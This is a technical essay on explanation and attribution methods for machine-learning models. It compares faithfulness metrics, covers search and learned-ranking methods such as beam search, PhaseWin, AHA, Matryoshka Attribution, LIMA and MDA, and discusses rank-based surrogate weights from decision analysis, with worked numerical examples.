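Different tests can prefer different explanations of the same output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one it is. They compare three explanations, using single removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other measures:

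| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But with only features 1 and 2, the model outputs just 1, while with only features 2 and 3 it outputs 7. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant separately, since removing them lowers the output by 2 and 1 respectively, but removing both lowers it by 19. The model apparently needs only one of the two.

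The example shows only that such conflicts are possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work on real models in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because an explanation can be read as more than one claim. A list of two features could mean that the model needed them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough, which sufficiency tests. A set of scores could predict how the output will change, or only rank the features. No test is the right one until someone decides which claim is meant. Of the eight published tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, only two, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, use the magnitudes, and the other six check an order or a list. A researcher who publishes scores and tests them only with insertion and deletion has not tested the magnitudes.

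### Elements that interact

Both MAS and infidelity assume that a good score matches the change an element causes. This requirement is clear if the elements act independently, because each one causes the same change no matter when the test removes it. If they interact, the change can depend on when the test removes the element, so there are several changes the score could be expected to match.

The magnitudes that do best on the infidelity test depend on which removals the test uses. In the earlier model, which multiplies two inputs of 1 and has a baseline of 0, removing either input or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the test uses only single removals, the best scores are 1 and 1, which are the occlusion scores. If it always removes both inputs, any two scores that add up to 1 have an infidelity of 0, including the Shapley values of one half each. If all three removals are equally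 likely, the best scores are two thirds each, with an infidelity of 1/9, because no pair of scores matches the change in output for all three.

MAS has a similar problem with redundant elements. If a model returns the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, inserting one of them produces the full output and the other adds nothing. Scores of 1 and 0 therefore have no penalty in the insertion test, while an equal split has an average penalty of 0.25. But the inputs are interchangeable, so there is no reason to give all the credit to one. In the deletion test, removing the first input changes nothing, and the equal split has the smaller penalty. MAS compares each score with an element's marginal gain in one particular order, whereas a Shapley value is an average over all orders, so MAS can penalize a Shapley value that is exactly correct by its own definition.

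Proportionality is a reasonable requirement when interactions are weak, or when the explanation states which changes its scores predict, but it is too strict as a general definition of faithfulness. Testing only the order does not avoid the problem, because interactions affect the order too. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, features 3 and 4 rank last when features are removed one at a time, but they are the most important pair to remove together. They also point out that dividing a joint effect between two factors can keep both off a notice that explains why a lender refused credit.

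An analyst can separate the error a method adds from the error that any set of scores would have. For a chosen distribution of removals, least squares gives the scores with the lowest possible infidelity. In the multiplication example, with all three removals equally likely, that minimum is 1/9 (about 0.11), and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1/6 (about 0.17). The difference of 0.06 comes from using Shapley values for a task they were not designed for. The remaining 0.11 comes from the interaction, and only an explanation that also scores the pair could remove it.

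## Methods that produce only an order

If a test result depends only on the order, a researcher can skip the attribution method and search directly for the order with the best result. Zhou and Shah call such a test solvable. No method can beat occlusion on a test that compares a ranking with the effects of removing each word alone, so occlusion already solves that test. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts a test as the measure of quality would use a method that does not optimize it.

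### Beam search over word orders

Their own method searches for the word order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Trying every order is out of the question. The sentences in SST, a standard collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, have 19 words on average, and 19 words have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders. But both measures are averages over lists of increasing length, so the first three words of an order already determine what the lists of length 1, 2 and 3 contribute. Beam search uses this to build orders from the top down:

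1. Try each word in first place and calculate what that one-word list contributes.
2. Keep the B best partial orders, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each of them with every remaining word, and add the contribution of the longer list.
4. Keep the best B again, and repeat until the orders are complete. Return the best one.

With a beam size of 1, this is greedy search, which can miss the best order when words are redundant. Suppose a review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "funny", and the model's output is 0.8 if at least one of the first two words is present, plus 0.2 if "funny" is. If greedy search maximizes only comprehensiveness, it deletes "funny" first, because deleting either of the other words doesn't change the output. The output then falls by a total of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 after one, two and three deletions. Deleting "superb" and "brilliant" first gives drops of 0, 0.8 and 1.0,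 which raises comprehensiveness from 0.35 to 0.45. A beam size of 2 also keeps one of those two words as a possible first deletion, so the search finds the better order.

On the SST test set, with a beam size of 100, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the five established methods in the comparison, had 0.682 and 0.033. The search was slightly faster, at 4.37 seconds per sentence against 4.75. With a beam size of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Beam search can discard the start of the best order, so it may not find that order even with a beam size of 100.

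An order that scores best on the test it was built for may be overfitted to that test. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways, starting with other tests that use only the order. Deleting words in the beam-search order changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words on average, sooner than with any other method (the figure for LIME was 28.1%). But the beam-search order agreed less well than LIME's with the effects of deleting single words, with a rank correlation of 0.438 against 0.527.

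The search might also exploit a model's odd output for one mangled sentence, in which case small changes to the order should ruin the result. Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks from every method. Beam search's comprehensiveness results fell slightly faster than the others but were still the best when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

Finally, Zhou and Shah trained classifiers on reviews with random labels and planted text that revealed the label, so that they knew which words the model had to use. When the planted text was a single word, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When it was a whole sentence, added to reviews of one class only, 92% of the top-ranked words were correct for beam search and 84% for LIME. When both classes had planted sentences, LIME did better, with 72% to beam search's 67%. Zhou and Shah say this is because deleting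 words from a review of one class does not turn it into a review of the other. Together, these checks suggest that the search finds good orders and overfits only a little, but not that its orders are the best for every purpose.

Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the method produces no magnitudes. The numbers it returns are the ranks in reverse, shifted so that their signs fit as well as possible, and they don't show whether one word is slightly or far more important than the next. Zhou and Shah give four reasons for accepting this: orders are easier to search than numbers, few researchers have studied what the magnitudes are good for, popular software shows only the top few words by default, and popular tests ignore magnitudes. The last reason has weakened since 2022 because magnitude-sensitive tests such as MAS now exist. It was never evidence that magnitudes are useless, since a test that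 ignores them cannot show whether they matter.

### Greedy search over image regions

For images, the usual search is greedy. It divides the image into regions and starts with none of them visible. At each step, it tries adding each remaining region on its own and keeps the one that most improves a score. The score of a set of regions is often the model's output on those regions alone, plus 1 minus its output on the rest of the image.

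The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of regions. With n regions, the search makes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 trials, and each trial runs the model twice. That is 2,550 runs for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by not trying every region at every step. Each phase of its search starts by measuring how much every remaining region would improve the score and accepting the best one. The search then compares the other regions' improvements with that of the accepted region. It drops regions with far smaller improvements, leaves those in the middle for the next phase, and puts those with similar improvements in a pool. It remeasures only the most promising regions in the pool, in a window of 16 at a time for 50 regions, and accepts or postpones them one by one. The phase ends when the improvements become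 too small compared with that of the first accepted region.

Earlier work justified greedy search by diminishing returns: a region adds less when more of the picture is already visible. Under that condition, greedy search provably comes close to the best set. Gu and colleagues prove that the two-part score cannot satisfy it unless the regions act independently, because the score of a set and the score of the rest of the picture always add up to 2. If returns diminish as the set grows, they must increase as the rest grows. But the rest is also a set of regions, so its returns must diminish too, and both can hold only if returns are constant.

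Their own guarantee rests on different assumptions: the regions fall into a few blocks, such as the parts of an object; the first region from a block brings most of the benefit; and no region lowers the score. If the number of blocks and the window size stay fixed, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of regions. The assumption that no region lowers the score is doubtful for real images, because a region can count against the model's answer, just as "yet" does in the example phrase.

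PhaseWin needs fewer model runs than greedy search, but its rankings are slightly worse. On photographs that one of the CLIP image models classified correctly, PhaseWin used 872 runs and reached an insertion area of 0.799, while greedy search used 1,736 runs and reached 0.824. For the object detector Grounding DINO, PhaseWin cut the runs from 2,549 to 537, and the insertion area fell from 0.520 to 0.479. For Florence-2, on the same dataset, it needed only about 14% fewer runs.

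The measured numbers of runs do not clearly confirm linear growth. When the number of regions for Grounding DINO doubled from 50 to 100, PhaseWin's runs rose from 537 to 2,853, more than fivefold, while greedy search's rose fourfold, so PhaseWin's proportional saving shrank. This does not contradict the theorem, because the window also doubled and a stopping threshold changed.

Most of the lost quality came from the approximately 13% of classification images in which a region's early measurements poorly predicted its later contribution. Without those images, PhaseWin was within 2% of greedy search.

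Both searches did less well on μ-fidelity, a version of the faithfulness correlation. For the same CLIP model, plain gradients scored 0.188, greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172, although gradients had an insertion area of only 0.440. One would expect this if the searches find good orders but the numbers attached to them are arbitrary. The evidence is weak, because the differences are small and greedy search slightly outperformed plain gradients on a second CLIP model.

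A complete ranking also cannot always contain the best list of every length. In the three-word review, the best single word to delete is "funny", while the best pair is "superb" and "brilliant". A ranking that starts with "funny" cannot have that pair as its first two words. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search for an unordered top-k list directly. Their method, TRACE, draws random sets of k regions, keeps the sets with the highest scores, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. They tried it on two models that had wrongly answered questions about which objects were in a picture. A single edit to the picture, based on the set that TRACE found, corrected 94% of one model's wrong answers and 96% of the other's. Such an edit doesn't require scores or an order within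 the set.

### Learning scores through soft sorting

Some newer methods return what look like ordinary attribution scores but optimize them for a test that depends only on their order. Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), the method in *Learn to Rank*, trains a neural network to produce a heatmap in a single pass, aiming for a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Ordinary sorting gives no useful derivatives, so AHA replaces it with a soft version during training.

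Training works on a grid of N regions, and a region's score aᵢ is the average score of its pixels. The soft sort compares each region's score with N evenly spaced target positions pⱼ, which run from 1 for first place down to 1/N for last. The match between region i and position j is −(aᵢ − pⱼ)². The method adds random noise to the matches, divides them by a setting called the temperature, and takes exponentials. It then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table until each sums to about 1. A region can then be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. Adding up each region's shares of the first k places gives a soft top-k mask, which partly reveals or hides each region.

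The formula does not pull the scores towards evenly spaced values, although it appears to. Expanding the square gives −aᵢ² + 2aᵢpⱼ − pⱼ². The first term is the same for every position and the last is the same for every region, so rescaling the rows and columns cancels both. Adding a constant to all the scores only adds terms of these two kinds, which also cancel. Once the rescaling has converged, the masks therefore depend on the gaps between scores, not on their distance from zero or from the targets.

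An example with two regions, whose target positions are 1 and 0.5, shows how large the gaps have to be. With a temperature of 1 and no noise, the higher-scoring region gets a share of first place equal to 1/(1 + e^(−gap/2)). If the scores equal the targets exactly, the gap is 0.5 and the share is only 56%, so the mask is nearly an even blend. A gap of 10 gives 99%. Without noise, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. The scores therefore get their unit from the soft sort's temperature, not from the model's output.

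*Learn to Rank* argues that the gaps still matter, because clear differences between scores produce decisive masks, which make the output change faster than blended ones. Training therefore rewards separating two regions when their order affects the result, but it doesn't reward making the gap proportional to the difference in their effects. Once a mask is almost fully decided, widening the gap changes almost nothing. How far the gaps grow then depends partly on how long training runs and on a separate penalty for isolated bright spots.

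On the order-only tests for one image classifier, AHA scored 0.473 (insertion area minus deletion area), close to the best competing method's 0.496, and took 0.016 seconds per image instead of 1.17. Three further training steps on the image itself raised the score to 0.527. On MAS, AHA scored 0.471 on a set of 5,000 images, against 0.497 for a slower method that optimizes each image separately and 0.230 for the next best method.

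This shows that the heatmap's magnitudes are not random and is the best evidence that their spacing carries some information. But MAS also rewards concentrated maps, and training for a fast change in output tends to produce them. MAS results depend, too, on the position of zero, which the deletion and insertion parts of the training loss do not determine. With training temperatures from 0.5 to 2, the MAS result stayed between 0.462 and 0.471. The proportions therefore seem fairly stable, although the network may have learned larger scores to compensate for a higher temperature, which MAS would not detect.

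### Learning scores through soft top-k masks

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that avoids sorting. The elements are components inside a language model, such as attention heads, which move information between words. The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour.

Each training example is a pair of inputs with different correct answers. The model reads the first input, and switching a component off means replacing its value with the one it has on the second. All scores start at 0, and every training step does the following:

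1. Draw a random k between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
2. Find the constant c for which the values σ(score + c) add up to k. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Use these values as a soft mask. A component with the value 0.8 keeps 80% of its own value and takes 20% from the second input.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the first answer, and adjust the scores to improve this.

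Because k varies, a single set of scores has to work for circuits of every size. The name comes from the way the smaller circuits nest inside the larger ones, like Russian dolls.

The final test uses hard masks, which keep the top k components fully and switch off the rest. The next table compares soft and hard masks for k = 2, using the word scores from S and T as if they were component scores. Multiplying the scores makes the differences visible, because the original scores are so close together that their soft masks would be almost flat.

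| Scores | superb | funny | truly | yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S × 10, soft mask | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| S × 10 plus any constant, soft mask | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| S × 100, soft mask | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| T × 10, soft mask | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| All of the above, hard mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The training loss can therefore differ between S and T, and between S × 10 and S × 100, but the test result cannot. The test checks circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, so swapping two components ranked between the same two cut-offs does not change the result.

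On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the margin by which a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, with the full model's margin set to 1, and reports the area under the curve across circuit sizes. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the margin, not that they reproduce the model more accurately. Arora and colleagues raise this problem and add a second measure, which counts how often small circuits still score the right answer higher. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution led for some types of component and came close behind Integrated Gradients for others.

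Adding a constant to all the scores changes no mask, so their sum is arbitrary. Under plain gradient descent, the sum stays at exactly 0 because the adjustments in each step cancel out. A negative score may therefore mean only that a component helped less than average, not that it worked against the answer.

At the start of training, the gaps between scores have a definite meaning. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately proportional to a weighted form of Integrated Gradients with the average subtracted. A component whose weighted value is twice as far above the average as another's therefore has about twice the expected score. Later steps weaken this relation because they mainly adjust the scores of components near the boundary of the current mask. The score of a component clearly inside or outside the mask changes little,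 however large the component's effect.

Even the first step can lose the effect sizes, depending on an optimizer setting. Most of the experiments used Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each adjustment by its typical size plus a small constant, epsilon. If epsilon is tiny, the division removes the size and leaves only the direction. Two components that always help more than average get the same expected score after one step, even if one helps a hundred times as much. A larger epsilon preserves the sizes. Arora and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ for large components and 10⁻² for finer ones such as single neurons, because ignoring the sizes can make training less efficient.

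### A check for any method

To find out what a method's numbers can mean, an analyst can apply increasing transformations to its output and recalculate everything the method optimizes or reports. Adding a constant, multiplying by ten, and cubing are enough to start with. Cubing keeps negative scores negative, so it preserves the order. For the training loss, the analyst should use the same random draws before and after each transformation, so that noise isn't mistaken for an effect of the transformation.

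| Quantity | Add a constant | Multiply by 10 | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search: objective and test | same | same | same |
| AHA: soft deletion and insertion in training | same | changes | changes |
| AHA: deletion and insertion tests | same | same | same |
| Matryoshka Attribution: training loss | same | changes | changes |
| Matryoshka Attribution: benchmark score | same | same | same |

For beam search, no column changes, so the numbers only label positions in the order. For the two learned methods, the training losses depend on the gaps between scores but not on where zero is, so ratios between their scores are meaningless, as on any interval scale.

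The check should cover every result in a paper, because some may use the magnitudes even when the main test does not. For example, Arora and colleagues found that circuits transfer better between two tasks when the tasks' scores have a higher Pearson correlation. Cubing the scores would generally change that correlation. The finding suggests that the scores contain useful information, but ranks might predict the transfer just as well.

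A change in the training loss shows that the spacing affected training, but the spacing may still not measure importance. To check whether the spacing depends on the training procedure, the analyst can retrain with a different temperature or epsilon and compare ratios of gaps, such as the gap between the first and second elements divided by the gap between the second and third. Shifting or rescaling all the scores does not change these ratios. If retraining changes the ratios but not the order, the spacing comes at least partly from the training procedure. If the ratios stay the same, the spacing may reflect something in the model, and the analyst can compare it with measured changes in the output.

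## Turning a ranking back into scores

Some methods produce only a ranking, but software may require a score for every element, and a heatmap needs a shade for every region. Numbers assigned to a ranking afterwards are surrogate scores. A formula can calculate them from the ranks alone, but they then contain no information about the model beyond the order. An analyst who still has the model can instead keep the order and measure the magnitudes with new runs. Both procedures return a list of numbers, so readers can't tell which was used unless the analyst says so.

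### Rules that use only the ranks

The best-known rules come from decision analysis. Someone choosing a flat may know that rent matters more than location, and location more than size, but not by how much. The usual method scores each flat on every criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. If the person can only rank the criteria, a formula supplies the weights. For n criteria, three common rules give the one at rank i these weights:

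- **Linear:** n + 1 − i, divided by the sum of the numbers from 1 to n
- **Reciprocal:** 1/i, divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n
- **Rank-order centroid:** (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)/n

Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, credits the linear and reciprocal rules to Stillwell and colleagues in 1981, and the centroid rule to Solymosi and Dombi in the 1980s and Barron in 1992. Barron and Barrett (1996) argued for the centroid rule in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. They compared three formulas and found all of them surprisingly good at picking the best option, with the centroid the most accurate.

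The centroid is the average of all the weights that a ranking allows. For four elements, the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and respect the ranking form the simplex described earlier, in which corner k divides the total equally among the top k elements. Every set of weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ is a mixture of these corners, in which corner k has the proportion k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), with w₅ = 0. If all the sets are equally likely, no corner is favoured, so each has an average proportion of one quarter. The average weights are therefore the averages of the corners:

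- rank 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521
- rank 2: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.271
- rank 3: (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.146
- rank 4: (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4)/4 = 0.063

Roszkowska gives the simplest case. With two elements, the top weight can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so its average is 0.75 and the other weight's average is 0.25.

The centroid minimizes the average squared error, assuming that all the possible weights are equally likely. Roszkowska also describes it as minimizing the maximum error of each weight, but this is true only for two elements. With four, the top weight can be anything from 0.25 to 1, so the centroid's 0.521 can be off by as much as 0.479, while a guess of 0.625 can be off by at most 0.375.

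### How well the rules fit

The next table compares the three rules with each word's share of the total absolute score in S and T.

| Rank by absolute score | Linear | Reciprocal | Centroid | Share in S | Share in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.271 | 0.105 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.066 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.167 |

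All three rules give "superb" too little of the total in S. Correcting the linear shares would mean moving 39% of the total from the other words to "superb", compared with 31% for the reciprocal rule and 27% for the centroid. The order is reversed for T, where the linear rule misplaces 7.5% of the total, the reciprocal rule 15% and the centroid 19%. The best rule depends on how concentrated the scores are, which the ranking doesn't show.

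Decision analysts found the same problem in simulations. In *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) drew random "true" weights and checked how often the surrogate weights led to the same best option as the true weights. They drew the true weights in two ways. The first treats all sets of weights that sum to 1 as equally likely, which is the assumption behind the centroid. The second draws each weight independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then divides by the total. Before the division, four such draws sorted from highest to lowest average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are in proportion to the linear weights.

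The centroid did better under the first assumption, and a variant of the linear rule did better under the second. With 12 criteria and 12 options, the centroid picked the right option 83.4% of the time under the first assumption, compared with 74.2% for the linear variant. Under the second, the figures were 73.4% for the centroid and 87.4% for the linear variant. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (2002) had already found that the centroid suits weights that must add up to a fixed total. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* concludes that the ranking of the rules depends entirely on how the simulation defines the set of possible weights.

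*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* avoids this problem by using a large sample of weights that real decision-makers had given. The centroid did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal rule, which adds the linear and reciprocal formulas, matched the real weights most closely. For four elements it gives 0.436, 0.273, 0.182 and 0.109. A rule that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did equally well on three of the four measures.

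These results are only a weak guide for attribution. People's priorities may not be spread out like a model's attribution scores, and picking the right option is easier than estimating the weights. In one of Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations, with three criteria and three options, equal weights led to the right option 73% of the time. If an analyst has the original scores for some similar inputs, a better guess is the average share at each rank across those inputs.

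The length of the list also affects the surrogate scores, often more than anything about the model does:

| Rule | Top share, 4 elements | Top share, 49 elements | First divided by second, 4 elements | First divided by second, 49 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 4% | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| Reciprocal | 48% | 22% | 2 | 2 |
| Centroid | 52% | 9% | 1.92 | 1.29 |

If an analyst adds 45 regions of blank sky to the bottom of a four-region ranking, the linear rule reduces the top region's lead over the second from 33% to 2%, although neither region has changed. The reciprocal rule keeps the ratio the same, but only because it always gives the first region twice the score of the second. The true ratio is 7.5 in S and 1.14 in T.

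### Restoring the signs

None of these rules produces negative scores. Zhou and Shah wanted signed scores from the word rankings that their beam search finds, because some words count against the model's prediction. The search gives the most important of n words a score of n, the second most important a score of n − 1, and so on down to 1. The method then subtracts the same number, k, from every score, choosing k so that as many words as possible have the same sign as their occlusion score.

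For S, the search would give "superb" 4, "funny" 3, "truly" 2 and "yet" 1. The first three words have positive occlusion scores and "yet" has a negative one. Subtracting k = 1.5 gives 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which have the right signs. If k has to be a whole number, only three of the four signs can be right, because subtracting 1 leaves "yet" at 0 and subtracting 2 leaves "truly" at 0.

The signs of the scores can't be recovered from the ranking, so this step requires running the model once on the full text and once for each word, with only that word removed. Four words therefore need five runs. Beam search has already made these runs, since its first step tries deleting each word on its own. Anyone who starts with only a published ranking has to make them.

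A shift can only split the list at one point, with positive words above and negative words below. If a word with a negative occlusion score ranks above one with a positive score, at least one of the two will have the wrong sign. Redundant words may have no sign to match. In the earlier review where either "superb" or "brilliant" was enough, removing one changed nothing, so both have occlusion scores of 0. The shift also leaves the spacing between scores unchanged. In the shifted scores for S, "superb" is 1.67 times as high as "funny", a ratio that has nothing to do with the model.

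### Measuring the gaps with the model

*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) describes Simos's method, which decision analysts use to record uneven gaps between criteria. People sort the criteria on cards and insert blank cards wherever they feel the gap is large. For an attribution, the analyst has to get the gaps from the model.

LIMA, an image method from *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), assigns scores to regions after a greedy search has ranked them. LIMA and PhaseWin belong to a family of methods that Gu and colleagues call ordered subset search. An earlier version of LIMA (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) returned the selected regions without magnitudes. The newer version adds magnitudes because the differences between neighbouring regions in the ranking are unlikely to be uniform.

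LIMA's magnitudes depend on two quantities. Consistency is how closely the model's representation of the visible regions matches the target, such as the name of a class. Collaboration is 1 minus the same measure for the rest of the picture. Let H be the sum of the two. The search itself uses a longer formula, which also gives consistency four times the weight of collaboration, but the scores depend only on H:

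- The region at rank 1 gets a fixed base value.
- Every later region gets the score of the region before it, minus the absolute change in H when it is added.

No score can be higher than the one before it, so the scores never contradict the ranking. Calculating H requires running the model on the top region, then the top two, the top three and so on, and each time on the remaining regions as well. For n regions that is 2n different inputs, counting the full and the empty picture. With 49 regions, this takes 98 runs, while the search that finds the order needs up to 1,660.

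### An example with three regions

Suppose a model outputs 0 for an empty picture, 0.60 for region a alone and 0.55 for region b alone. The two regions largely duplicate each other, so together they give only 0.65. Region c always adds 0.10, so the whole picture gives 0.75. The ranking is a, b, c.

Inserting the regions in ranked order and scoring each by its marginal gain can produce scores that don't match the ranking. Here the gains are 0.60 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.10 for c, so c scores higher than b despite ranking below it. Region b gains so little because a is already there.

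To apply LIMA's rule, we can use the model's output as the measure of how well a set of regions matches the target:

| Visible regions | Consistency | Collaboration | H | Change in H | LIMA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 | 0.95 | not used | 1 |
| a, b | 0.65 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| a, b, c | 0.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values are 0.35 for a, 0.30 for b and 0.10 for c. Region a gains 0.60 when it comes before b and 0.10 when it comes after, for an average of 0.35. Region b gains 0.55 when it comes before a and 0.05 when it comes after, for an average of 0.30. LIMA puts b much closer to c than to a, while the Shapley values put it much closer to a.

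The difference comes from how each method uses the change. Adding b changes H by 0.60, because the output for the visible regions rises by 0.05 and the output for the remaining regions falls by 0.55. This large change is evidence that b matters, but LIMA treats it as the distance between b and the region before it. The more H changes when a region is added, the lower that region's LIMA score. If the effect of c doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, its Shapley value would also double, but its LIMA score would fall from 0.20 to 0. In the original example, a fourth region with no effect would score 0.20, the same as c.

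The developers reason that a region which adds little must be about as important as the one before it. This makes sense if the new region duplicates the previous one, but a patch of blank background also adds little. They use the absolute change so that a harmful region gets a lower score. As a result, the scores don't show whether a region raises or lowers the output. If c always lowered the output by 0.10 instead of raising it, its score would still be 0.20.

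The changes in H would make better scores than the numbers LIMA calculates from them. Starting from an empty picture, where H is 0.25, the changes are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. Halving them gives the exact Shapley values, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10. They match because each change in H is the sum of a region's marginal gains in the order a, b, c and in the reverse order. When regions interact only in pairs, each region of a pair comes second in one of the two orders, so averaging the orders splits the joint effect equally, as Shapley values do.

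LIMA's rule works in one common situation, when regions act independently and each region's effect is a fixed fraction of the one before. For example, if four regions have effects of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, their LIMA scores are 1, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Every gap between scores is twice the gap between the effects, so the scores are correct on an interval scale, although their ratios are wrong. The rule fails for S, where the effects fall steeply and then level off. With S as the true effects, the LIMA scores would be 1, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.68, because LIMA's calculation does not use the large effect of "superb".

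Chen, Liang and colleagues compared these scores with equal steps of 1 between neighbouring regions, which have the same even spacing as the linear rule. Their measure was μ-fidelity, the version of the faithfulness correlation mentioned earlier:

| Model | Equal steps | LIMA scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| ImageBind | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| LanguageBind | 0.389 | 0.410 |

LIMA's scores had a higher faithfulness correlation than equally spaced scores on all three models, but only by 4% to 5%, so most of the correlation comes from the order. The comparison doesn't test the position of zero, because the faithfulness correlation doesn't depend on it.

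### Fitting magnitudes to the response curves

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, use the measured changes as scores and correct them only where they contradict the order. Their method, MDA, explains vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. It first searches for a patch order that does well on insertion and deletion, then chooses magnitudes that do well on Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares each patch's share of the score with the model's response.

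To rank the patches, MDA starts with a blurred picture and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the output most, until the output reaches 90% of its value for the full picture. Those patches take the top ranks. It ranks the rest from the bottom up, starting with a black picture and repeatedly adding the patch that leaves the output lowest. To save time, it tests only a limited number of candidates at each step, taken from the ranking of a faster attribution method.

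It then sets the magnitudes in four steps:

1. Record the model's output as the patches are inserted in order, and again as they are deleted in order.
2. Turn the deletion curve upside down so that it rises, and average it with the insertion curve.
3. Find the curve closest to this average whose steps never get larger from one patch to the next. Closeness means the smallest sum of squared distances, and the curve must start at 0 and end at 1.
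4. Give each patch the size of its step, multiplied by a factor that falls from almost 2 for the first patch to 1 for the last. The factor breaks ties.

In the example with regions a, b and c, the insertion curve is 0, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75. Deleting the regions in order lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.65, 0.10 and 0, so the inverted deletion curve is 0, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.75. The average of the two curves is 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75, and its steps are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10. These are again the Shapley values, because insertion and deletion measure each region's gain in two opposite orders. The steps already decrease, so the third stage changes nothing.

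If the method used only the insertion curve, the steps would be 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10, and the third stage would have to correct the increase from 0.05 to 0.10. The closest curve whose steps never increase has steps of 0.59, 0.08 and 0.08. Regions b and c then tie, and the factor in the fourth stage puts b ahead. This factor can noticeably change the shares in a short list. For three regions it is 5/3, 4/3 and 1, which raises a's share of the total from 47% to 54%. In a grid of 196 patches where the first few have nearly all the credit, their factors are all close to 2 and the shares barely change.

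Averaging two orders does not give Shapley values when three or more regions interact. If a model outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all visible, the average curve gives a and c 0.5 each and b nothing, although the three regions are interchangeable. The third stage changes the steps to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which is closer to the Shapley values of one third each, but only because of the rule that steps cannot increase. MDA inserts patches into a blurred picture but replaces deleted patches with black, so its two curves don't measure gains from the same baseline.

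The following table gives the main results, from 5,000 images per model. Each number is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and the comparison is with the best of seven other methods:

| Model | Order-only: MDA | Order-only: best other | MAS: MDA | MAS: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, 16-pixel patches | 0.624 | 0.565 | 0.497 | 0.329 |
| ViT-tiny, 16-pixel patches | 0.617 | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.326 |
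| ViT-base, 32-pixel patches | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.356 |

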